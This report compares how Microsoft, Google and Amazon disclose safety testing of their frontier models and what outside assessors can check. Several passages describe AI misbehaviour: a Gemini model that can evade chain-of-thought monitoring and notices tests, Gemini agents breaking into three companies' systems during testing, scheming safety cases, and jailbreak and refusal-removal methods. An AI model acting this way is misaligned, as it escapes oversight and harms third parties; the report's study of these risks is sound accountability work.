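There may be an innocent explanation for the lack of a published rating. MAI-Thinking-1 may have stayed below the level that calls for a deeper assessment, which would explain why Microsoft AI put dangerous-capability tests out of scope. The framework may not have covered the model, since a standard estimate puts its pre-training at about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for the strictest duties. Microsoft may also have rated the model without publishing the result. It could have said which explanation was correct in one sentence of the model card, without helping an attacker or a competitor.

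Whether the framework covers MAI models matters more for the newer ones. It calls for screening as soon as pre-training ends, so if it covers MAI-Base-2, Microsoft should already have a first result. Microsoft describes MAI Code 2 as close to the frontier in coding, and coding ability is part of the framework's definition of high risk from autonomy. If Microsoft lets customers fine-tune a model that has already had a deeper assessment, the framework calls for another.

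### The Code of Conduct and the annual report

In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a Code of Conduct for its MAI models, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Such a code sets out how models should behave, which gives outsiders a standard to test against, and a consultation lets them object to a rule before it is final. Only tests can show whether a model obeys a given rule, such as a ban on helping with pathogens. The consultation came three months after MAI-Thinking-1's release, so the tests in the June paper can't show whether the model follows the finished code.

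Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the third in an annual series, covers the whole company. Its topics include policies for sensitive conversations between people and AI, and training for older adults affected by AI-enabled fraud. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also reorganised its internal Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications. The online summary, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, describes a central pre-release check that teams have addressed the risks, and mentions evaluation partnerships with government institutes.

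Microsoft argues for this broad approach on the grounds that many harms depend on how a product uses a model, so testing the model alone would miss them. For example, a medical chatbot and a coding assistant can run on the same model but need different safeguards. The report can therefore help a reader judge whether Microsoft has people and procedures for managing such risks. It can't replace test results, because a company with a careful review process can still approve a model after weak tests. If Microsoft listed the MAI models that went through the process and what the reviewers required for each, readers could connect its account to a particular model.

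## What has Google published about Gemini, and when?

Google tests Gemini for the dangerous abilities that Microsoft left out of scope for MAI-Thinking-1, and it publishes more about severe risks than Amazon does. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. But in March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety document, and critics were still protesting five months later.

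Google now publishes a short model card for a flagship model, covering its training, benchmark scores, limitations and safety. It sometimes also publishes a longer report on severe risks, in which it assesses the model against its own safety framework.

### From first access to safety report

Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, keeps a dated list of its cards in *Model cards*. The table combines that list with launch reports. "First access" means the first time anyone outside Google had access to a model.

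| Model | First access | Model card | Severe-risk results | Days from access to card; to results | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, subscribers and developers | 16 April 2025 | June 2025, in a technical report | 22; 68–97 | UK AI Security Institute and unnamed others |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, general release | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | 0; 0–12 | Yes, according to Google |
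| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, vetted cyber defenders | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | 13; probably 13 | On weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026, vetted cyber defenders | Not on Google's list in late November | No date known | Unknown | Early testing by security companies |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026, subscribers and developers | November 2026 | No separate report cited at launch | 0; unknown | None on severe risks cited at launch |

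Google did best with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a model card ready on launch day, when the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, according to *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025). The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google, 2025) also includes more about training data and intended uses than earlier cards did. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told Albergotti that nothing can replace hundreds of millions of users trying a model in different ways. He is probably right, but those users may not know they are part of a test, which is a good reason to publish the safety results before they get the model.

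The list gives only the latest date for each card, so delays calculated from it can be wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it shows 27 June 2025, which would give a delay of 94 days instead of 22. For Argon, 13 October is probably the original date, since Google also published a safety post that day, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

The list can also lag behind releases, so Carbon may have a card that Google hadn't yet added. Neon was missing too, although Google had linked to its card in the launch post. Sada El-Balad's *ثورة في عالم البرمجة .. جوجل تكشف عن Gemini 4 Neon* quoted benchmark scores from that card shortly after the launch post.

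### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro became available through Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, and Gemini Advanced, a paid version of the chatbot. Promptfoo (2025), which tests AI models for security, gives the launch date as 25 March. Google had promised governments several times, including at a 2024 summit in Seoul, that it would publish information about its models' abilities and risks.

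On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a card a week later. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that the broken promise mattered less than the fact that, without a card, nobody outside Google could know whether it had done any safety evaluations. The spokesperson's statement partly answered this, but it contained no results that anyone could assess.

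Google published the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April. It was six pages long, and in it Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager", according to Fortune. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported other experts' complaints that the card lacked important safety details. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

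Fortune also carried a complaint that Google gave no results for fine-tuned versions of its models, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google has since published model cards for some variants. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, and a card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use followed in October.

The fuller technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in June. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, rated the detail on biological and chemical tests "moderate" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "high" for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Anthropic had reported more than ten such evaluations, including an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons. Even after the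 extra months, Google had disclosed less about these risks than Anthropic, though far more than DeepSeek, which had published nothing on them.

At the end of August, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The card and the technical report were both available by then, so the dispute was mainly about timing. Google told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. A check by a government institute is evidence that Google took testing seriously, but it gives the public no findings, and Google's reply didn't explain why customers had the model for three weeks before the card was published.

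### Does an experimental label change who is exposed?

Google's other defence was that the March model was experimental, which fits its wider practice. Its list of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released that model only as an experiment.

This argument has some merit. Experimental models change quickly, and Google had a new version of 2.5 Pro by 6 May, six weeks after the first. A long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. By labelling a model experimental, Google also warns businesses not to build an important service on it, since Google may withdraw it.

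But subscribers could use the March model in the chatbot they already had despite the label, and a person looking for help with a pathogen would care only about what the model could do. Google also applied the labels inconsistently. The April card called the March model a "Preview", but the May update renamed it "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for the new version. By then people had been using the March model for six weeks under both names.

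Google also said it had completed its evaluations before the release, so it could have published a page or two of main results on launch day, with the version and date, and left the long report for later. This wouldn't have required the model to be final.

A staged release can reduce exposure if the company controls who gets access. Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon: our next era of frontier intelligence* and gave it first to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. The programme had 650 partners by the time Carbon was released, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Argon reached the Gemini app and Google's AI search later, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* notes. A 13-day wait for the card therefore affected far fewer people than the 22-day wait in 2025.

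Giving a model to a small group can still create large risks. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google offered these defenders, and its own internal teams, a version without cyber guardrails. A dishonest employee at one partner could have misused that version more easily than the public one. According to The Indian Express, Google's engineers were already using Argon for debugging and other daily work when Google announced it. A word such as "preview" doesn't describe either group's access well. To judge whether a report came in time, an assessor needs to know how many people could use the model, how the company chose them and which safeguards were on.

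### Capability levels and early warnings

Google assesses severe risks under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. The most important thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The AI research CCLs apply to models that substantially accelerate or automate AI development, so they give an earlier warning than Amazon's threshold.

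The April 2026 revision added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for less extreme harm. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the TCL for weapons covers attacks causing "significant" harm, while the corresponding CCL covers "severe" harm. The other new TCL, for stealth and situational awareness, concerns whether a model can understand its circumstances and hide its actions well enough to undermine human control. A model that reaches either TCL triggers a risk assessment and safeguards proportionate to the lower level of harm.

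Google also uses alert thresholds, which give an early warning before a model reaches a CCL. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in November 2025. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, reports a further increase in cyber ability. According to the passage quoted by ConductAtlas, that model had also passed the alert threshold but was still below the CCL, and Google was continuing to deploy safeguards. In October, Google could no longer rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL itself. Readers can therefore follow the increase across three models in eleven months. Amazon has no published level between "below the threshold" and "above it", so its conclusions on Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite look the same even though Lite helped people plan radiological attacks.

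How well these levels track real danger is uncertain, as Google acknowledges. It chose which weapons scenarios to test using published research, past cases, surveys of experts and its own judgement. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise, rather than to predict how many people an attack would kill.

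### The Argon report

Google set out its conclusions in the executive summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three levels:

- the first cyber CCL, which means considerable help for people planning high-impact cyberattacks
- the first CCL for weapons, because of the biological information the model could give
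- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness

Google makes this judgement about the "unmitigated model", which is the right basis for a claim about ability. In a separate chapter, Google tests how many kinds of misuse the safeguards catch and how well they resist jailbreaks. Amazon's Nova Premier report mixed the assessment of ability with that of safeguards.

The wording is still awkward because it hedges twice, with "cannot rule out" and "approaching", so it would be true of a model that had crossed the level and of one that was some way below it. It is reasonable and cautious for Google to add safeguards without waiting for proof. But an outsider checking whether Google followed its framework needs to know which levels the company treated as reached.

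Google's safeguards include filters on prompts and answers, probes that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and action against users' accounts. Google also monitors Argon's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and has a team that responds to alerts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, a detailed review of both documents, finds the description of these safeguards vague. Google does make one specific commitment, which is to avoid training Argon directly against its monitors. If it rewarded the model for reasoning that the monitors did not flag, the model might learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them.

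Mowshowitz concludes from the report that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Argon is also much more likely than earlier models to notice that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse with customers, so good alignment scores are weaker evidence for Argon than for its predecessors. Google addresses this problem in the weapons section, in a part on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

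Google also assessed how much its models speed up its own research. Models were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved, and Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. About two weeks after Argon's wide release, Kavukcuoglu introduced Carbon by saying that Google's researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". Both statements can be true, since automating one part of a job may save little time overall. But Google based its finding on a broad judgement of many kinds of evidence, and Mowshowitz warns that such judgements work only if the people making them take safety seriously.

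### What the numbers show

Some of the clearest figures on Gemini's cyber abilities come from Google's launch announcements, where Google uses them as advertising. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, and Carbon scored 71%. On ExploitGym, Carbon scored 54.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, and Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero. Google points out that defenders need to be able to write working attacks to find out which flaws are most urgent. Attackers could use the same skill, so Carbon's ExploitGym score supports Google's decision to treat cyberattacks as a severe risk.

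Mowshowitz complains that he often couldn't tell what a safety score in the Argon report meant. He also found that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* has similar problems. It reports a "misaligned action rate" of 0.09% in Google's tests of the model as an agent. If this means 0.09% of tasks, Neon misbehaves in about one task in 1,100. If it means 0.09% of individual actions, and each action carries the same independent risk, the chance that an agent misbehaves at least once in 100 actions is 1 − 0.9991^100 ≈ 8.6%. Google's tests may be harder than ordinary work, which would make both figures too high for typical customers, but readers still need to know which one applies.

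Google also reports that Neon refused only 1.98% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of legitimate computer work. AWS gave no such figure for Nova 2 Lite. But Google's announcement gives no success rate for the cyber and biological misuse that the safeguards are meant to stop, and describes the protection as "comparable" to Carbon's.

That comparison matters because Google now releases models so quickly. According to The Free Press Journal, Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, and it replaced Argon. Google says Carbon uses the same layers of safeguards as Argon, and that Neon's are comparable to Carbon's. The 217-page report is about Argon, so applying it to Neon means relying on both of Google's comparisons. The report's findings on safeguards may well hold for Neon, but its ability test results may not, since Neon scored 90.5% at finding vulnerabilities on SEC-bench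 Pro and Carbon scored 88.2%, although Neon is the faster and cheaper model. The Neon score may come from the cyber version, which only vetted defenders get.

Google has left similar gaps before. In July 2026, five months after the release of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed a full severe-risk report only for Gemini 3 Pro. For 3.1 Pro, outside assessors had to rely on the summary in the model card.

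### Outside testers and independent findings

Outsiders tested whether Argon would help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google's report gives each of these tests a separate section, but none is longer than two pages. A section that short can summarize the main findings but can hardly include the methods, conditions and results an assessor would need to check them.

In May 2026, Gemini agents that the security firm Irregular was testing for Google connected to the internet and broke into the systems of three other companies, according to 444's *Kiderült, hogy a Google AI-ja feltörte három cég rendszerét* (2026), a Hungarian news report that cites CNN. Google's vice-president for security, Heather Adkins, said the company informed the three victims immediately and changed the design of its tests. Irregular told its main competitors in late July. The public did not learn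 of the break-ins until September, after Google had published cards for three more Gemini models, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

There were good reasons to tell the victims first and give them time to repair their systems. But a four-month delay is hard to justify for those reasons alone, especially once Irregular's competitors knew. The incident was also important evidence about the model and the test, and readers who relied on Google's documents could not take it into account.

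Outsiders can do more when Google publishes a complete argument. Google DeepMind had set out a safety case, a structured argument that its models were unable to scheme, or secretly work against their developers' wishes. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found it unusually explicit about its structure, the tests it depended on and some of the ways it could be wrong. They also wanted a safety case to state which decision it is meant to support, since evidence good enough for a small trial may be too weak for a release to millions of people.

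Their review did not require secret access because the argument was public. The review also casts doubt on Google's argument that a model can't scheme if it lacks stealth and awareness of its situation, because Google can no longer rule out that Argon is approaching the level it tracks for those abilities. Google therefore has to rely more on monitoring and on evidence that the model is not disposed to deceive anyone, and both are harder to demonstrate than a lack of skill.

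### Compared with Amazon and Microsoft

Readers have a better chance of checking whether Google followed its own rules than whether Microsoft did. Google publishes the date of each version of its framework, which shows that version 2.0 was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out and version 3.1 when Argon did. For Argon, Google also names the levels that caused concern and the safeguards it added. Microsoft's documents on MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash contain no comparable rating. Google's report also covers how Argon behaves, including whether it cheats on tasks.

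Amazon is more open about some individual tests. Readers can compare its conclusions with METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite and check its summary of Nova Premier's biology answers against the underlying figures.

Microsoft discloses much more than Google about how it built its model, so an outsider can estimate the computing used to build MAI-Thinking-1 but not Gemini. Microsoft also published the model's jailbreak results beside those of named rivals. In Argon's 14-page card, Google wrote only that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and readers must turn to the long report for more.

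## What can outsiders test for themselves, and what are invited assessors shown?

Outsiders can check some of a cloud provider's claims without its help. Anyone with an account can buy access to most in-house models, and anyone with enough hardware can run the ones with open weights. Outsiders can see internal records, unreleased models and release decisions only if the company lets them.

### Testing as a customer

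Access through a model platform is cheap. Business Today reports that Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo on Bedrock. At those prices, a test with 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and answers of 2,000 tokens each costs about $65. Paying experts to write the prompts and judge the answers costs far more.

An outside tester can vary the prompt, the standing instructions that come before it, the tools the model can use and the length of its answers. She can also repeat one prompt hundreds of times to find rare failures. Some models offer several reasoning settings but may hide the reasoning, as Nova 2 Lite does. If Nova 2 Lite refuses to explain how to make a toxin, she can't tell whether it was responding to the danger or to signs of a test.

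Customers can loosen some of the filters, but doing so does not undo the model's safety training. Google lets developers relax or switch off some of Gemini's filters, such as those for harassment and dangerous content, but other protections, including those for child safety, always stay on. AWS lets approved businesses loosen some of Nova's content moderation within fixed limits.

AWS also limits how much each account can send, and *Nova Premier* lists payment history and fraudulent use among the reasons for changing a customer's limits. An outside tester who opens a new account and sends thousands of requests for bomb instructions would look much like the customers AWS wants to stop.

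Results can also depend on which of a provider's services the tester uses. Individuals can try Nova on a public website, nova.amazon.com, but AWS warns that parts of its service card for Nova 2 Lite don't apply there. A jailbreak that works on the website may therefore fail on Bedrock, or the reverse. Privacy also differs. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it keeps what people type on the website but doesn't store the prompts customers send to Nova through Bedrock. Bedrock is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants to reuse secret questions on the next model.

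Testers can still learn a lot from prompts alone. In 2025, for *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. Some attacks used a single prompt, and others spread the request over a longer conversation. The longer attacks succeeded 25.86% of the time against Google's small Gemma 3 1B, the lowest rate, and 92.78% of the time against a Mistral model, the highest. They worked two to ten times as often as the single prompts.

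Microsoft AI found a similar pattern in its own tests of MAI-Thinking-1, where attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded about six times as often as attacks that simply disguised the request. A high score on separate prompts, such as AWS's 98% for Nova 2 Lite, may therefore poorly predict how well the model resists a persistent attacker. But success rates depend on the attack software and on what the graders count as harmful, so readers can't compare Cisco's figures directly with Microsoft's.

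### Rules against bypassing safeguards

A tester may break the platform's rules just by trying a jailbreak. AWS's terms forbid customers to use Bedrock to disable or bypass the safety filters in the service or its models, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. AWS can also ask customers for information about their content to check compliance. AWS may never enforce these rules against a university, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the account can't rely on that.

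Amazon has a process for reporting flaws, but participants must agree not to share their findings with third parties. A researcher who finds that Nova will help with a nerve agent can therefore either report it through that process and tell no one else, or publish it and risk losing her account.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers protect people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, by promising not to take legal action against them or suspend their accounts. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who gets in.

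Attackers could pose as researchers. Universities or nonprofits could reduce this risk by vouching for testers in advance, but that would leave out people without the right connections. A provider could also block a suspicious account at once and restore it after an appeal. The promise not to sue carries less risk because it doesn't help anyone get past a filter, and a provider could make it without changing its systems.

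### The retirement of Nova Premier

Even a tester who follows all the rules can lose access to a model. Amazon released Nova Premier to all customers on 30 April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025). AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists Premier as moving to the Legacy state on 13 March 2026, with an end date of 14 September. New customers can't use a Legacy model. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and they can't start training new custom versions.

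Amazon published its risk report on Premier on 7 July 2025, which gave outsiders without an account 249 days to read it and start testing. New customers could no longer get access after that. A virologist who learned in April 2026 that Premier had answered 61% of the biology prompts it should have refused could not have tested whether Amazon had since fixed this, unless she was already a customer.

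AWS's records leave some doubt about what happened next. Its page for Premier gives the end date as both 14 September 2026 and no sooner than 31 October, and puts the launch in October 2025, six months after the real one. By November AWS had listed three other Amazon models, Canvas, Reel and Nova Sonic, as retired, but it listed Premier neither as retired nor as due to retire. AWS may have kept it running for some customers, but new assessors had already lost access in March.

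Requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Amazon could use this exception to give assessors access to old models, which it would need to run only when someone wanted to repeat a test. Without such access, nobody outside Amazon can find out whether Premier's failures on the hacking exercises came from a lack of skill or from its safety training. Outsiders also can't follow METR's advice to repeat tests with the safeguards off once Premier is retired.

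Premier's case follows from AWS's general rules. For models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, AWS promises at least 12 months of service, with at least the last six in the Legacy state. A new tester may have only six months in which to start. If the company publishes its severe-risk results two months after launch, as Amazon did with Premier and Lite, about four months remain to start testing after publication. For newer models, customers must check the retirement policy on each model's card, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

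Amazon could discontinue Nova 2 Omni without ever publishing a risk report on it. The company introduced the model as a preview in December 2025, at first for Nova Forge customers, and later cut back its development, as eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) describes. Krishna and colleagues promised reports on other Nova models only once they became generally available. If Omni never leaves preview, Amazon can keep that promise without publishing severe-risk results for it.

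### What testers can do with Ergo's weights

Amazon can't withdraw Ergo in the same way, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. But running them takes data-centre hardware, which most academic groups would have to rent. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s, according to *Amazon Ergo*, a German guide to the model and its licence (Cornelißen, 2026).

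They could also pay another company to run Ergo for them, but any company with annual revenue of $20 million or more needs a separate contract with Amazon before it can sell access to the model. The limit applies to the company's total revenue, not only its revenue from Ergo, so most large hosting companies need Amazon's agreement.

Amazon released the weights in three formats that differ in how precisely they store each parameter. The most precise format needs 16 chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Lower precision can slightly change a model's answers, so a tester should state which format she used. If she also publishes her prompts and settings, another group can repeat the test on the same model years later.

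With the weights, a tester can also run Ergo without Bedrock's filters and train it further. For example, she could train it on worked solutions to hacking exercises, then test it on new ones. A determined attacker could do the same, so these tests give a better estimate than prompting alone of the most an attacker could get from Ergo.

She can also study the model's internals. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues gave harmful and harmless instructions to 13 open-weight chat models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. By comparing each model's average internal activity on the two sets, they found a single pattern that accompanied refusals. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

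Removing refusals helps answer the question Amazon's tests of Premier left open. If a model still can't finish a hacking exercise once it no longer refuses, it is more likely to lack the skill. The largest model in the experiment had 72 billion parameters and Ergo has 1.1 trillion, so the method might need changes to work as well on Ergo.

Ergo's licence forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards deliberately. Cornelißen writes that versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face by 2 December, a day after the release. An attacker can download one of these and ignore the licence, but a university's lawyers probably won't ignore it, so the rule hinders careful testers more than the people it is meant to stop. Amazon could solve this by adding an exception for safety testing.

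The licence also forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. This protects any private information in the data, but researchers use similar methods to check whether a model memorised benchmark questions. If Ergo can recite a test problem word for word, its score on that test is weak evidence of its ability.

Outsiders could start by testing Ergo in languages other than English. Amazon lists only English as Ergo's language on Hugging Face, but models trained mostly on English text can usually answer in other languages. Testers can check whether requests that Ergo refuses in English succeed in Khmer or Yoruba, as some requests did with MAI-Thinking-1, and publish the success rates.

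### What the weights leave hidden

An assessor still has to rely on Amazon for information about Ergo's training data, its use inside Amazon, the decision to release it and the filters on Bedrock.

Customers' conversations won't help much either. Amazon keeps no prompts or answers from Ergo on Bedrock, and its operators can't access the systems that run it, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Businesses have good reasons to want this privacy, but it will leave investigators with less evidence of what Ergo contributed if someone uses it in an attack.

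An assessor would most like to know how Ergo performed against the thresholds in Amazon's safety framework. Amazon published a model card alongside the weights and has said that it assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy. Those categories alone don't show whether Ergo reached the thresholds. A test for harmful content usually measures how often a model gives harmful answers, while the thresholds concern what it is able to do.

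The results for Nova 2 Lite may not apply to Ergo, because Lite struggled with individual engineering tasks, while Amazon designed Ergo for long ones. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine learning benchmark, still far behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 57.5. Ergo is therefore probably well short of automating AI research by itself, but a new assessment would have to confirm this.

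The timing of the results also matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova. If Amazon takes as long as it did with Nova, a report on Ergo will appear between 26 January and 7 February 2027. When the uplift study of Lite found a problem with radiological weapons, Amazon could change the filters for every customer at once. It can't do this for people who have downloaded Ergo, and it can't take the weights back. Tests of a model with open weights therefore have to be complete before release, and the developer has little reason to hold back the main results after that.

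### Checking Amazon's performance claims

Outsiders were much quicker to check how capable Ergo is. Amazon claims that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports, and first or second among all the open-weight models it compared. Three of the seven benchmarks are Amazon's own, and Amazon left out models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

By 2 December, Artificial Analysis had given Ergo 38 points on its Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that Amazon treats as Ergo's main rival, had 47, according to Cornelißen. Ergo also trails the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, by 27 points on the index, compared with one point on DeepSWE, which Amazon ran itself.

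Amazon's figures could still be right, because the index covers much more than coding. Amazon's own results suggest that Ergo is less impressive at other tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Ergo came sixth of the eight open-weight models in Amazon's table. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's AI models, also conceded that Ergo doesn't match the best closed models.

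Amazon marks which scores come from public leaderboards that others run. Only two of Ergo's twelve scores come from these, and Kimi beat Ergo on both, by 73.3 to 70.0 on AutomationBench-AA and by 1,672 to 1,615 on Briefcase-AA, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess. By the usual Elo formula, a 57-point lead means that Kimi would win only about 58% of direct comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−57/400)) ≈ 0.58).

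A customer could therefore learn within a day that Ergo is strong at coding but weaker at general tasks than the launch announcement implies. Severe risks take much longer to check. Artificial Analysis can run an automatic benchmark on any new model, but Amazon's uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite needed nearly 800 people and a panel of experts. A university would have access to Ergo but probably couldn't afford to repeat the study on it.

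### Open and closed Qwen models

Open weights help most when the developer discloses little else, as with Alibaba. The company scored zero out of ten for risks and safeguards in the 2025 transparency index, but outsiders have been able to test many of its Qwen models. The experiments at Cisco and by Arditi and colleagues included Qwen models, and neither group needed Alibaba's permission.

Having the weights also lets testers keep working on a model after a platform removes it. AWS plans to remove Qwen3 Coder 480B, a large programming model, from Bedrock on 30 March 2027. Anyone who has downloaded it can still test it after that date, which nobody outside Amazon can do with Nova Premier.

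Alibaba now keeps its most capable model, Qwen4-Max, closed, as it did with earlier flagships, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. The open weights of Qwen3.8-Max were an exception among its largest models.

This puts Qwen4-Max in a worse position than most closed models from the other providers. Alibaba released it without a technical report or model card, and outsiders can't inspect its weights. They could test how much Qwen3.8-Max helps with weapons and treat the result as a rough minimum for Qwen4-Max, since newer models are usually more capable. They can't estimate Qwen4-Max's safeguards this way, because Alibaba may have strengthened or weakened them between the two releases.

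Closing the weights has a safety advantage, because Alibaba can add filters and stop serving a customer who misuses the model. But Alibaba would have to publish how well the filters work to reassure anyone outside the company.

### What government testers make public

Government institutes can test for dangers that universities can't safely study, such as those involving the details of a nerve agent. In May 2026 Microsoft and Google reached testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Such agreements make it more likely that experts see a model before the public does. But the public can't learn from the agreements alone which version the experts tested, for how long, or what they found.

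The public may learn little about what outside assessors find. In its earlier reply to critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google mentioned the UK institute's check but none of the findings.

Amazon reported no government evaluation of Nova Premier and named no government reviewer for Nova 2.0 Lite, but it may have made different arrangements for Ergo. If an institute did test Ergo, Amazon could easily name the institute and the version it tested.

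Institutes can be much more open about models they don't need permission to test. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government has an obvious interest in publicising the weaknesses of Chinese models, so such results are worth checking against other tests, which the open weights make possible.

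The same institute could now test Ergo or Qwen3.8-Max and publish the results without asking Amazon or Alibaba. With closed models, the institute depends more on the company's goodwill, especially if it wants a version without filters. Companies may share more if they know the results will stay private, and some findings about weapons should stay private. But an institute could publish the model version, the length of the test and whether it had concerns that the company hadn't resolved.

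### Assessors inside the company

Two developers whose models AWS sells on Bedrock have recently let outsiders see far more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares these arrangements with METR's review of Amazon's Lite.

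| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR staff | Much of what an employee can | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | What falls within each organisation's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
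| Amazon's review of Nova 2.0 Lite, published January 2026 | METR | Mainly test results that Amazon shared | Amazon printed METR's statement in its own report |

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom to investigate than OpenAI gives its assessors. If a METR employee at Anthropic hears that a team skipped a test, she can probably look for the records herself, whereas an assessor at OpenAI may first have to show that the question falls within the agreed scope. But OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different specialities. Goodfire and Transluce, for example, study what happens inside models, so the four together may notice problems that METR alone would miss.

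The rules on redaction could matter more than the access assessors get. Most of what an assessor sees inside a company is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI's right to remove confidential information could cover a great deal if OpenAI interprets "confidential" broadly. Anthropic's commitment to redact only narrowly is better for readers, but its value also depends on how Anthropic applies it. Reports on either company could follow SecureBio's practice of stating whether omissions affect the conclusions.

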